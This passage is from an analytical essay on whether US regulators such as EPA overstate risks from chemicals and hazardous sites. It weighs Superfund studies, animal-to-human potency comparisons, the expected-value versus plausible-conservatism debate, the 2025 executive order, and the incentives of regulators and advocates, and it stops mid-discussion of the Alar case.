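The largest sample comes from Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) recalculated the risks at 141 sites, replacing EPA's cautious values for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and the amount people swallow with means. EPA's estimates were 27 times as high as the ones based on means. Overstating each of the three inputs threefold would produce the same ratio, so the gap need not come from a single extreme assumption.

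With mean values, more than 40% of the sites that required cleanup would have moved into the range where EPA can choose whether to act, and the rest would still have required cleanup. Viscusi and colleagues did not adjust EPA's potency figures, and they thought that adjusting other cautious inputs might widen the gap.

But part of the ratio of 27 reflects a decision about whom to protect rather than error. People differ in how long they live near a site and how much they swallow, so an estimate for a heavily exposed person should be higher than one for the average person.

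This objection does not apply to Burmaster and Harris (1993), *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, which compared EPA's guidance with EPA's own goal. The agency had decided that, after a cleanup, no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its target. Its guidance then told assessors to combine several cautious exposure values. Burmaster and Harris argued that this combination exceeded EPA's own definition of the "reasonable maximum exposure", so cleanups had to be much stricter than the agency had chosen. The stacking formula makes this plausible, since three inputs at their 95th percentiles would leave about 1 person in 460 above the target, while EPA had been willing to accept 1 in 10 or 1 in 20.

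Many of the people counted in these estimates did not live at the sites. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, EPA generally asked whether a site would be safe if someone later built homes there and children ate the dirt or drank from the aquifer. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied 130 sites and found that regulators did not distinguish between risks to actual and hypothetical residents, and that politics influenced the risk targets they chose.

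The same two researchers did not think every Superfund risk was inflated, and wrote in *Superfund and real risks* (1994) that some chemicals at the sites were far more dangerous than people generally appreciated. Their figures describe the programme as it was when they began their work. *The Superfund Debate*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that many of the issues they raised have since received attention, though not always in ways they would like.

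### Animal estimates against human data

Comparing a chemical's potency in animals with its potency in people tests the chain more directly. Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988), in *Correlation between carcinogenic potency of chemicals in animals and humans*, did this for 23 chemicals with suitable animal and human data. They analysed the animal results in many ways, and almost all of these produced potencies that correlated strongly with the human ones, with coefficients as high as 0.9.

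A strong correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration, since the coefficient would be the same if every animal-based figure were ten times too high. Goodman and Wilson therefore examined the ratio of human to rodent potency, with doses measured per kilogram of body weight. From the data of Allen's group and an earlier set, they concluded that the ratio was centred on about 1, with a lognormal scatter whose standard deviation corresponds to a factor of five. EPA's multipliers, 13 for mice and 5.9 for rats, were more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

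EPA's mouse multiplier of 13 lies at about the 94th percentile of the distribution of the ratio. The long upper tail pulls the mean ratio up to roughly 3.7, so the multiplier overstated the expected potency by a factor of about 3.5. The rat multiplier lies near the 87th percentile and overstated the expected potency by a factor of 1.6. Some of the scatter almost certainly comes from poor records of human exposure, in which case the true ratios vary less and EPA's overstatement was larger.

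Finkel drew a more favourable conclusion from the comparisons available in 1989, which covered about two dozen substances. One research group had found that cautious extrapolation agreed fairly well, on average, with the potencies in people. He added that the human estimates might be too low, because they generally came from small groups of relatively healthy workers. His reading is compatible with Goodman and Wilson's, because rodent potencies range over five orders of magnitude, and on that scale an average overstatement of a few times counts as fair agreement.

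The comparison has weaknesses that reduce what either side can claim from it:

- It covers high doses only. Goodman and Wilson said explicitly that they were not testing the extrapolation from high doses to low ones, which is where the models differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.
- Averages hide large individual errors. The National Research Council concluded in 1993 that predicting potency in one species from another could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.
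- Some of the agreement between species may be an artefact. Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993), in *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?*, explain that a statistically significant result, short of tumours in every animal, forces the estimated potency into a narrow range set by the highest tolerable dose. Rats and mice tolerate similar doses, so their potencies match almost automatically. This has less force against the human comparison, because most human figures come from workplaces and not from tests at the tolerable limit.
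- The sample favours chemicals that do cause cancer in people, whereas an overestimate should be worst for chemicals that harm only rodents.

Goodman and Wilson had tried to deal with the last of these. They took 22 chemicals that cause tumours in rodents but had shown no clear effect in people, and used the rodent results to predict how many cancers would occur among the people studied. For 18 chemicals, the prediction was consistent with the human data. Two had too little human data to judge, and two conflicted with the prediction, possibly because of an unsuitable animal test in one case and uncertain human exposure in the other. The 18 consistent results are weak evidence that the predictions were accurate, because the expected number of cancers was often too small for the study to detect. In those cases, a much lower potency would also have been consistent with the data.

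### Where the estimates ran low

Several steps in risk assessments tended to understate risk. Finkel cited studies showing that dispersion models often predicted lower concentrations than people measured, especially over complicated terrain. Assessments also commonly left out indirect exposure, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, even though it is often larger than direct exposure. And they treated all people as equally susceptible, like laboratory rodents from a single inbred strain.

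Even the straight-line model of dose and risk may not always have been cautious. Researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health found that, for many chemicals, the curve that best fitted the data was steeper at low doses than at high ones. This undercuts the assumption that a straight line always gives an upper bound on risk, but the finding covers only doses for which there are data, and these are usually far higher than the public's exposure.

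EPA was sometimes more restrained in estimating risks other than cancer. When it tightened the limit on lead in petrol in 1985, it estimated that the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. It counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered them. The estimate would have been many times higher if EPA had extended the results to the whole population, as it did for benzene with results from working-age men.

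### Methylene chloride

In the late 1980s EPA cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent used to strip paint and decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of nine. EPA also reassessed other chemicals, including arsenic and dioxin, and by Finkel's account every reassessment proposed up to 1989 lowered the potency estimate, generally by a factor of about ten. Critics of conservatism could take this pattern as an admission by EPA that its earlier estimates had been too high.

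Finkel thought the methylene chloride cut went in the wrong direction. Researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences had analysed the uncertainty in the new estimate and found that EPA might well have raised the old one by a factor of 1.5 if it had wanted a figure with only a 5% chance of being too low. That figure would have been 13.5 times the new estimate.

Finkel's 1994 appendix suggests how this could happen. EPA had replaced a simple default model with one that used more data. The old model used cautious input values, while the new one used central values or values whose caution nobody had assessed. The new model may have given a better central estimate, but it added uncertain inputs, and EPA did not carry their uncertainty through to the final estimate. Some of the ninefold drop therefore came from the estimate being less cautious, although it looked like the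 result of new knowledge about the chemical.

Later decisions differed. In 1997 OSHA tightened its workplace rules after concluding from animal and human data that the existing limits left workers at significant risk (*Occupational Exposure to Methylene Chloride*). EPA, which deals with much lower exposures, reduced its inhalation estimate again in 2011. In 2020 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, objected that another EPA evaluation "grossly and systematically underestimated" exposure to the chemical and its risks, and said that EPA's own scientific advisers had raised two of the flaws.

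EDF had earlier disputed a broader claim that EPA overshoots. According to EDF in 2017, two scientists, Dourson and Beck, had argued that EPA's limits for 24 chemicals, including methylene chloride, were 2.5 to 150 times too strict. EDF found it suspicious that all 24 corrections loosened the limits. This could happen if EPA were consistently cautious or if Dourson and Beck had looked only for limits they could loosen, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

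Much of the recent argument is about thresholds, doses below which a carcinogen does no harm. If thresholds are common, extrapolating in a straight line from high doses exaggerates the risk of small exposures without limit. Finkel and Gray (2021), in *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand*, accept that very small doses may be harmless but deny that this matters to most decisions, because regulators often want to cut exposure to perhaps 5, 10 or 100 times below the doses studied, and a threshold far below that level doesn't change the benefit of the cut. They also think it would be a coincidence if thresholds usually sat just below the lowest doses at which studies can detect harm.

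The argument that benzene risk estimates are not too high is strongest for workplaces. OSHA's limit for benzene is 1 part per million, and the roughly 10,000 samples it has taken from individual workers over 30 years average about 2 parts per million. For outdoor air, EPA had to extrapolate the risk down to parts per billion. That leaves a much wider range in which there could be a threshold below which benzene does no harm, and if one exists there, the estimate is too high.

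## Whether risk estimates should lean high

People who agree on how far EPA's estimates overshot can still disagree about whether that was a fault. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought it was, arguing that cautious estimates direct effort towards the wrong risks and can even lead a regulator to choose the more dangerous of two options. They also thought that such estimates hide a value judgement and that officials eventually stop believing them.

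### Misordered priorities

If every estimate were ten times too high, a regulator could still rank risks correctly, but uneven exaggeration can reverse the ranking. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance A that is twice as carcinogenic as a substance B. If assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, true risks of 2 and 1 become estimates of 4 and 10, and B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides and the regulator bans B, farmers will switch to A and cancers will increase.

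Cautious methods are likely to exaggerate risks unevenly because they exaggerate most where people know least. Governments count road deaths accurately, so in the dispute over air bags, analysts considered a twofold difference between estimates of lives saved large. Alternative estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Cautious methods also make new products look worse than old ones. Nobody knows how much people will use a new product, which encourages analysts to assume an upper bound, and they often don't assess the risks of the product it would replace.

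When EPA decided in 1985 to cut lead in petrol, it estimated that the cut would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous blood lead by 150,000 and bring benefits at least three times its costs. Critics objected that this would probably put more benzene into petrol. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the concern was legitimate but the comparison was lopsided. EPA had extrapolated the benzene risk down from much higher workplace exposures, while for lead it had counted only effects that studies had documented at or near existing exposures. It left out any harm to children below the official danger level, although many studies suggested that harm began at about half that level.

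The comparison did not block the rule. Even the cautious benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations. Further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded petrol. The episode therefore shows only how misordering could happen.

Nichols and Zeckhauser relied for evidence of actual misallocation on a review by John Morrall, who found that cancer rules cost much more per life saved than safety rules. Inflated risk estimates would make the true gap wider, since they exaggerate the number of lives that cancer rules save. But they may not be the only cause of the misallocation. Congress sometimes required zero risk from carcinogens, as it did for food additives, and such a law produces expensive rules whatever the risk estimate.

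Finkel conceded part of this point in his National Academies appendix. He proposed that EPA keep the level of conservatism roughly constant across assessments and calculate separate central estimates only for ranking. A constant level would help a good deal. If every final estimate were exactly at the 95th percentile of a lognormal risk, it would be between one and about four times the mean, unless the uncertainty were extreme. Uneven caution could then misorder two risks only if their means were within a factor of about four. Multiplying five inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, can instead produce an estimate nearly 870 times the mean.

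### When the cautious choice is the riskier one

Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a person who must be exposed to one of two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone who compares worst cases will choose A. But B's expected risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so choosing A doubles the person's chance of cancer.

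A common defence of upper bounds is that people are risk averse. Nichols and Zeckhauser agree that people are, and that a homeowner may sensibly pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. But insurance changes what happens after a fire, whereas choosing between A and B doesn't change the possible outcomes, which are cancer or no cancer. Only the probability matters, so B is better for anyone who wants to avoid cancer.

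Others defend high cancer estimates on the grounds that people dread cancer more than other deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply that a society that cares more about progress by weak readers should give that progress more weight when it chooses between reading programmes, not exaggerate how well the programme for weak readers works. If the weight is stated openly, people can ask whether it is right. A 20-year-old, for example, might prefer a cut in the risk of a fatal car crash to an equal cut in the risk of cancer, because avoiding the crash would save more years of life.

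They predicted that officials who discover the inflation will discount the estimates by an amount they choose themselves, and will rely more on affordability and short-term politics. They gave no example of this, and they thought that few officials knew how inflated the estimates were.

The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, has since described a similar case. One site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out. When staff tested the interlock by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened because the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger the lock. The Forum warned that such events can bring the whole safety process into disrepute.

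### The expected-value rule

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report a range of estimates with the probability of each, and officials to base most decisions on the mean. Suppose one set of assumptions gives a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, and scientists think the first has a 90% chance of being right:

```
0.9 × 1 in 100,000  +  0.1 × 10 in 100,000  =  1.9 in 100,000
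```

The expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. This is a fifth of the cautious figure but nearly twice the most likely one, so officials who follow the rule still take the worse possibility into account.

The weakness of this method is that the 90% and 10% are hard to estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that for several critical steps, such as extrapolating from high doses to low ones, nobody could judge these probabilities objectively, so assessors would have to ask experts for subjective ones. A poor guess has a limited effect when the models' risk estimates differ only by a factor of ten. But if the worse model gave a risk of 1 in 100, the expected risk would be about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that this model is right, and halving that probability would roughly halve the expected risk.

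### Plausible conservatism

Where scientists have several plausible models for filling a gap in knowledge, Finkel wanted EPA to adopt the one that gives the highest risk estimate, but he did not defend assuming the worst case at every step. EPA would describe the uncertainty in the numbers fed into the model, and the risk manager would openly choose how cautious to be about them. He thought EPA should drop a default model once there was a general consensus among knowledgeable scientists that a different model was at the cautious end of the plausible range.

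Finkel's main argument was that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. An industry coalition had compared EPA's estimates to an inflated forecast of how long a taxi ride to Dulles Airport would take. Finkel thought the example favoured caution, because a sensible traveller would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late. If the queue at the ticket desk might take no time or 20 minutes, she would allow more than ten.

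According to decision theory, if each minute late is k times as bad as each minute early, a traveller should allow enough time to be punctual with probability k/(k + 1). She should therefore plan for the 95th percentile of journey times if she thinks a late minute is 19 times as bad as an early one, and for the median if she thinks they are equally bad. This supports Finkel's claim that any choice of estimate, including a "best" one, reflects an attitude towards overestimating and underestimating.

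He found a similar judgement in how EPA used animal data. EPA normally used data from the most sensitive group of rodents, while critics thought it more scientific to pool all the groups, usually four. But people may resemble the most sensitive group, in which case the other three only dilute the best evidence. An assessor who pools the data without knowing which group people resemble is also guessing.

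Finkel also made a legal argument. The Clean Air Act requires an "ample margin of safety" for some pollutants, and in 1987 a federal court held that EPA may, and perhaps must, allow for the limitations of risk assessment when it sets that margin. This shows that Congress wanted cautious decisions, but it does not settle whether the caution belongs in the estimate or in the limit that EPA sets afterwards.

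He also thought that undiscovered factors, such as unsuspected exposure routes or interactions between chemicals, would more often add to a risk than reduce it. If he was right, the expected value itself should be higher. Nichols and Zeckhauser's rule would then require assessors to raise it, and doing so would not be a deliberate overestimate.

### How much extra weight caution needs

Finkel said that conservatism favours one kind of error when uncertainty makes errors unavoidable, but does not determine how much society should spend to save a life. He did not accuse his opponents of undervaluing life. An example with invented costs shows how strong the preference for one kind of error has to be.

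Suppose the chemical in the expected-value example reaches a million people, causing 10 cancers if the low estimate is right and 100 if the high one is. Society is willing to pay $10 million to prevent a cancer, and a filter that removes the chemical costs $300 million. If the low estimate is right, the filter prevents $100 million worth of cancers, for a net loss of $200 million. If the high one is right, it prevents $1 billion worth, for a net gain of $700 million. The filter's expected loss is $110 million, so a regulator who follows the expected-value rule would reject it, while one who uses the high estimate would buy it.

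That purchase makes sense only if a dollar lost by failing to protect people is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a dollar wasted on needless protection ((0.9 × 200) / (0.1 × 700)). This extra weight is on top of the $10 million per cancer, which already covers the value of the lives. Finkel suggested that it might come from the irreversibility of death or from people's regret at having failed to act. As evidence that the public wants it, he cited the wording of statutes and the habits of professions such as structural engineering and medicine, but neither shows how large the weight should be.

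An upper-bound estimate also doesn't put a fixed weight on failures to protect people relative to waste. If the high estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, a regulator who relied on it would be counting those failures as about 28 times as bad as waste. Someone who thinks a ratio of 2.6 is reasonable might well reject 28, but would see the same estimate of 100 cancers in both cases.

Regulators can also build caution into the decision, without inflating the probability of harm. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes a rule that Talbot Page proposed in 1978, which weighs the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous substance against the cost of wrongly restricting a safe one. If the first cost is 19 times the second, a regulator should restrict anything with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. Page thought the first cost was much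 larger for most environmental risks. The rule fits products that people can easily give up, such as food colourings, but would be much less strict about a chemical that hospitals need.

### The opposing appendix

McClellan and North, two other members of the 1994 committee, answered Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They objected to making new evidence pass a test of caution before it can replace a default, because they argued that so strict a test would discourage the research needed to produce that evidence. They had no objection to cautious defaults where data are missing.

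Their example was formaldehyde. The default method put the upper bound on the cancer risk from breathing one part per million at 1.6%. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde reached the tissue where cancers might start. Measurements in rats lowered the upper bound to 0.28%, and later measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, about a 48th of the original. The lower bound stayed at zero.

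They also argued that assessors should not report a single number, because whoever picks the cautious assumptions then in effect makes the policy, and scientists are no better qualified than other citizens to make that value judgement. They thought Finkel's traveller would rather be told, for example, that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance traffic will add another 10 to 30, and that there is less than a 5% chance the drive will take more than an hour. She could then decide for herself how early to leave. Finkel replied that someone still has to choose which models to present, unless assessors report every conceivable interpretation of every study.

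On some points the two appendices were closer than their tone suggests. Both opposed reporting only an average when one theory gives a risk of zero and a rival theory gives a high one. For dioxin, EPA had tried to choose an estimate between those of two theories of its potency. Finkel thought that EPA should have left its estimate unchanged and, if it judged the estimate probably too high, loosened the standard. McClellan and North recount that EPA's scientific advisers took much the same position in 1989. In that case, all of them wanted the value judgement to be made in setting the standard rather than in estimating the risk.

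### Disasters

In the examples so far, each cancer counts the same whether it happens alone or alongside thousands of others. Nichols and Zeckhauser asked whether this should change when a whole society is exposed, using their two chemicals as examples of competing pesticides. A causes about ten extra cancers a year. B has a 5% chance of causing 100 a year and a 95% chance of causing none, an average of five. (They say a million people are exposed, but these totals are consistent with 100,000.) Some people would choose A because its worst case is smaller.

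The same reasoning appears in arguments about nuclear power. Some observers had suggested that the loss from an accident grows with the square of the number killed, which makes one accident with 1,000 deaths as bad as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser were extremely sceptical. Under the square rule, the expected loss is 100 for pesticide A (10 squared) and 500 for pesticide B (5% of 100 squared), so A is the better choice. Any exponent above about 1.3 gives the same answer.

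B's probability of being dangerous stays at 5% throughout this calculation. Someone averse to disasters can choose A without claiming that B is more dangerous than the evidence suggests, and others can argue about the exponent. Raising the probability instead would hide the exponent and make the number unreliable for other decisions, such as whether to pay for more tests of B.

The question is harder for irreversible catastrophes. A regulator who makes hundreds of small decisions by expected value can hope that the errors roughly balance, and can correct a mistake about one solvent. Neither is true of a disaster that cripples the society making the decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not address that case because they thought attitudes to large disasters were mostly irrelevant to carcinogens, which cause scattered cancers.

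Still, the impossibility of correcting a mistake can justify counting the loss as larger or tolerating less risk, and neither requires a higher probability estimate. Someone who finds Righetti's estimate of 1% a year for a deliberate epidemic intolerable can object to that level of risk without raising the estimate to 10%.

A practical argument for estimating high is that officials might treat a 1% risk as nothing, in which case an inflated figure might produce a better decision than an honest one. But the assessor would have to know how strongly officials discount small probabilities, and inflating the figure would stop working once officials learned about it and discounted further.

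The physical situation sometimes justifies a margin even without any special aversion to disasters. The Safety Directors Forum thinks conservatism matters most near "cliff edges", where a slightly higher value leads to a different kind of accident. For example, if a liquid turns out to be radioactive enough to heat itself, an analysis based on the average liquid would miss whole sequences of events. Finkel's traveller has the same problem, since a minute's delay can make her miss her flight.

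### Matching the limit to the estimate

A risk tolerance means little unless people know what kind of estimate to compare with it. Suppose a regulator accepts lifetime risks of up to 1 in 10,000, but its estimates run 27 times too high, as EPA's Superfund estimates did when compared with ones based on means. A site will then pass only if its mean-based risk is below 1 in 270,000, a much stricter limit than the one the regulator announced.

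The opposite mismatch is also possible. If lawmakers chose 1 in 10,000 because they expected cautious estimates, and assessors then switched to means without changing the limit, sites with a cautious estimate as high as 27 in 10,000 (about 1 in 370) would pass. Changing the method therefore changes the policy unless the limit changes with it. Adjusting the limit corrects the problem only if the exaggeration is fairly even across estimates. If some estimates are five times too high and others 100 times, no single limit can correct both.

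The Safety Directors Forum deals with this by separating two kinds of analysis. Design basis analysis checks whether a plant's safeguards can cope with the faults it should withstand. It compares radiation doses with fixed thresholds, such as 20 millisieverts to a worker, and needs conservative estimates. Probabilistic analysis estimates the overall risk and should normally use best estimates. The Forum wants the final result of a design basis analysis to be conservative, but not every input, because cautious inputs compound.

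One of the Forum's cases involves 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste. The average activity was 0.3 gigabecquerels, the 90th percentile was 2.0 and the highest was 29. Assuming every container was as radioactive as the worst one would overstate the average activity about a hundredfold. The Forum suggests that an analyst could use the 90th percentile for most containers and treat the top 1% separately, perhaps with an extra safeguard.

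The Forum also describes how exaggerated estimates can cause harm. They can lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation to guard against an accident whose risk was overstated. They can also delay the dismantling of a hazardous building. These are plausible ways for distorted federal assessments to increase net risk, as Belzer had claimed they might.

Some of the Forum's advice could bias results in the opposite direction. If a calculated dose comes out just above the threshold, between 20 and 40 millisieverts, the advice tells analysts to search hard for excessive caution to remove. If the dose is 19 and the calculation was demonstrably cautious, it tells them to accept the result. Each correction may be sound, but if analysts recheck only the results above the threshold, the results as a whole will drift downwards. The guide comes from the companies that have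 to meet the thresholds, and it is not binding.

### Hidden optimism in a nuclear plant

Overstating every failure probability can understate how much risk rises during a dangerous period. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) shows this with an invented safety system that has two independent barriers and fails only if both do. The best estimate is that each barrier fails once in 1,000 demands, but a cautious analyst uses 1 in 100. When one barrier is out of service for maintenance, the system's failure probability rises 1,000-fold under the best estimate but only 100-fold under the cautious one.

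| | Each barrier fails | Both in service: system fails | One out for maintenance: system fails | Maintenance compared with normal | Share of yearly risk from 12 hours of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 times riskier | 12% |
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times riskier | 58% |

The cautious analyst exaggerates each barrier's chance of failure tenfold. This overstates the risk a hundredfold in normal operation, when there are two barriers, but only tenfold during maintenance, when one is left. The factor by which maintenance raises the risk therefore looks ten times smaller than it is.

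Operators often justify maintenance with a "time at risk" argument, in which the plant is more vulnerable but only briefly. On the cautious figures, 12 hours a year in that state looks like a minor contribution to risk. On the best estimates, those 12 hours account for more than half of the year's risk, and a manager who wanted to make the plant safer should start there. Because the cautious figures still overstate the total, they can be used to check whether the plant is below a fixed limit, but they mislead anyone who uses them to compare one state of the plant with another.

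### The 2025 US order

The argument against leaning high became US government policy on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires them or they are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action.

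The order's main examples of worst-case thinking came from outside chemical regulation. One was a projection of the right whale population that the fisheries service thought was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court had overturned the service's opinion based on it. The other was a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal by 2100 than the estimated recoverable reserves.

Much of the order resembles what McClellan and North wanted, including a duty to document how uncertainty carries through a model. But it does not define "overly precautionary" or tell agencies to use expected values. It has no matching limit on unlikely assumptions that are too optimistic, although the duty to be open about likelihood covers those too. The exception for legal requirements should leave room for statutes that require a margin of safety. In each agency, a senior appointee, who may be political,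 oversees how alleged violations are handled.

EPA has since cited the order in proposing changes to how it evaluates chemicals already on the market. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists several of these changes. The agency would regain discretion over which uses and exposure routes to include, would judge each use separately, and could take workers' protective equipment into account. Assuming that workers wear masks may be more realistic if they do wear them, but leaving out a real exposure route pushes the estimate below the expected risk.

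EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), criticised IRIS, the agency's central programme for estimating how toxic chemicals are, in the memo *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*. He wrote that stacked conservative assumptions can produce a "safe" level far below what occurs naturally. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics had said that its IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels found naturally in the human body.

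That comparison does not measure the exaggeration, because a natural exposure can be harmful, as radon is, and a limit below the natural level is not necessarily a mistake. Fotouhi also cited an EPA calculation that two cautious choices, the dose-response model and the statistical upper limit, had made the value up to five times too strict, which is a substantial overstatement but far smaller than a factor of 10,000.

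He proposed moving toxicity estimates to the offices that write the regulations and having those offices review their past uses of IRIS values. He reasoned that the estimates involve policy judgements, which depend on the law that each office applies. McClellan and North also wanted risk managers to make such judgements, but by overriding an estimate openly and labelling the change as policy. If one office produces both the estimate and the rule, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether new evidence or a preferred policy lowered an estimate.

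Raw Story's *Trump officials pressuring agency to approve risky products in absurd tests* (2026), which relays a CNN report, reports that current and former career employees in the EPA's chemical safety office feel pressure from political appointees to play down the risks of everyday consumer products. In 1986 Nichols and Zeckhauser warned that people who did not understand how much deliberate overstatement risk estimates contained might see attempts to remove it as an effort to politicise the science and weaken protection.

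## Incentives of regulators and advocates to overstate risk

Some EPA employees describe pressure to play down risks, but regulators also have reasons to overstate them, including fear of blame. The families of people killed by an approved drug can find out what happened and sue, but hardly anyone can identify the people a rejected drug would have saved.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that this asymmetry leads the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to give too much weight to deaths that a drug causes and too little to deaths that it would prevent. They express a patient's choice in a simple formula:

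```
value of taking the drug  =  s  +  i  −  w × r
```

Here s is the chance of surviving without the drug, i is the chance that the drug saves the patient, r is the chance that it kills the patient, and w is the extra weight on deaths that the drug causes. If only survival matters, w is 1 and the drug is worth taking whenever i is greater than r.

When Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer, her doctors were reluctant to perform a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4% of patients. The couple asked how much it would improve her chance of survival, and the doctors guessed 10%. Refusing would have made sense only if dying from the transplant was more than 2.5 times as bad as dying from the cancer. She had the transplant and recovered.

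Some of the evidence that regulators fear blame comes from officials themselves. In the early 1980s, Viscusi and Zeckhauser trained FDA staff in decision analysis and asked why they didn't want to rely on subjective estimates of uncertain risks. Most said they did not want to be responsible for another thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that had caused severe birth defects in Europe.

Viscusi also asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two contrast agents for CT scans. The old one was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but some scientists put its risk at zero and others at 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug had the lower expected risk, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected an uncertain drug to bring more liability if a patient died. That choice would cause about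 three extra deaths per million scans on average.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that outsiders cannot easily see how the FDA balances safety against benefit. The agency's median time to approve a drug also fell between 1993 and 2003, from 22 months to about 12 for ordinary drugs and from 14 to about 6 for urgent ones.

Blame also affects decisions more directly than risk estimates, since an official can reject a drug while accepting an accurate estimate of its risk. It probably affects the estimates through the analysts who make them. According to the National Academies, analysts' sense of responsibility encourages cautious assumptions, because they think a false assurance of safety is far worse than a false alarm.

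### Public fear

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can set off a self-reinforcing process, which it calls an availability cascade. Some people believe a claim about a danger because others seem to believe it, while others repeat it or keep quiet about their doubts to avoid disapproval. Both make the danger more prominent in public discussion, which makes it seem more likely and persuades more people.

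Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In 1980 the press reported that 11 of 36 residents in a government study had chromosome abnormalities. Someone had leaked the study before EPA finished reviewing it, and scientists later discredited it. The state governor's panel reviewing the evidence endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. But the news coverage continued, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law the same year. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

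Kuran and Sunstein picked their cases to illustrate harmful cascades, so the cases do not show how often public alarm is exaggerated. They also say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, cites asbestos and the synthetic hormone DES as real dangers that governments were too slow to address.

In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) tested whether strong emotion makes people ignore probability. They asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one probability and one description, which either mentioned only cancer or called the cancer "very gruesome and intensely painful".

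| Cancer risk | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

Students paid about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large when the description was plain, but nearly the same for both risks when it was vivid. In a second experiment, students said how much they would have to be paid to accept a painful but harmless electric shock immediately after class. The median was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening.

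Each group had only 12 to 23 students, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. In the shock experiment, a few students named very high prices, and the average price for a certain shock was about twice the average for a 1% chance.

The students were also stating what they would pay or accept, not how likely they thought the harm was. If people largely ignore probability, an advocate gains little by inflating it and more by describing the harm vividly. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect a poster of a car wrapped around a tree to do more to deter drunk driving than a statement of the odds. An inflated number matters more to an audience, such as a regulator, that compares it with a limit.

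### Politics at the cleanup sites

Elected politicians pass public fear on to agencies and add interests of their own. Viscusi and Hamilton studied Superfund cleanups and found that both politics and biases in how people perceive risk influenced the risk targets. Regulators' choices were consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. Political factors also affected how much regulators would spend to prevent one case of cancer, especially at the least efficient cleanups.

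These findings concern targets and spending, which are risk management decisions. EPA's risk estimates for Superfund sites ran high, but this study does not show that politics was the reason. A politician who wants a thorough cleanup can get one through a strict target without anyone changing the risk estimate.

### Alar and the 5,300 children

An advocacy group has more freedom than an agency to choose which number to publish and how to present it. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, published an estimate of the cancer risk from Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the trees longer. As Finkel reported that year, NRDC estimated that as many as 5,300 of the country's 22 million preschool children, or about 1 in 4,200, might get cancer during their lives because of Alar they consumed in childhood. Kuran and Sunstein write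 that the cancers would appear by age six, but Finkel describes a lifetime risk.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, the estimate rested on the first half of a two-year study by Uniroyal, which made Alar. Rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar had no more tumours than usual, but rodents given high doses of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1% of Alar, had more. NRDC extrapolated from these results to children.

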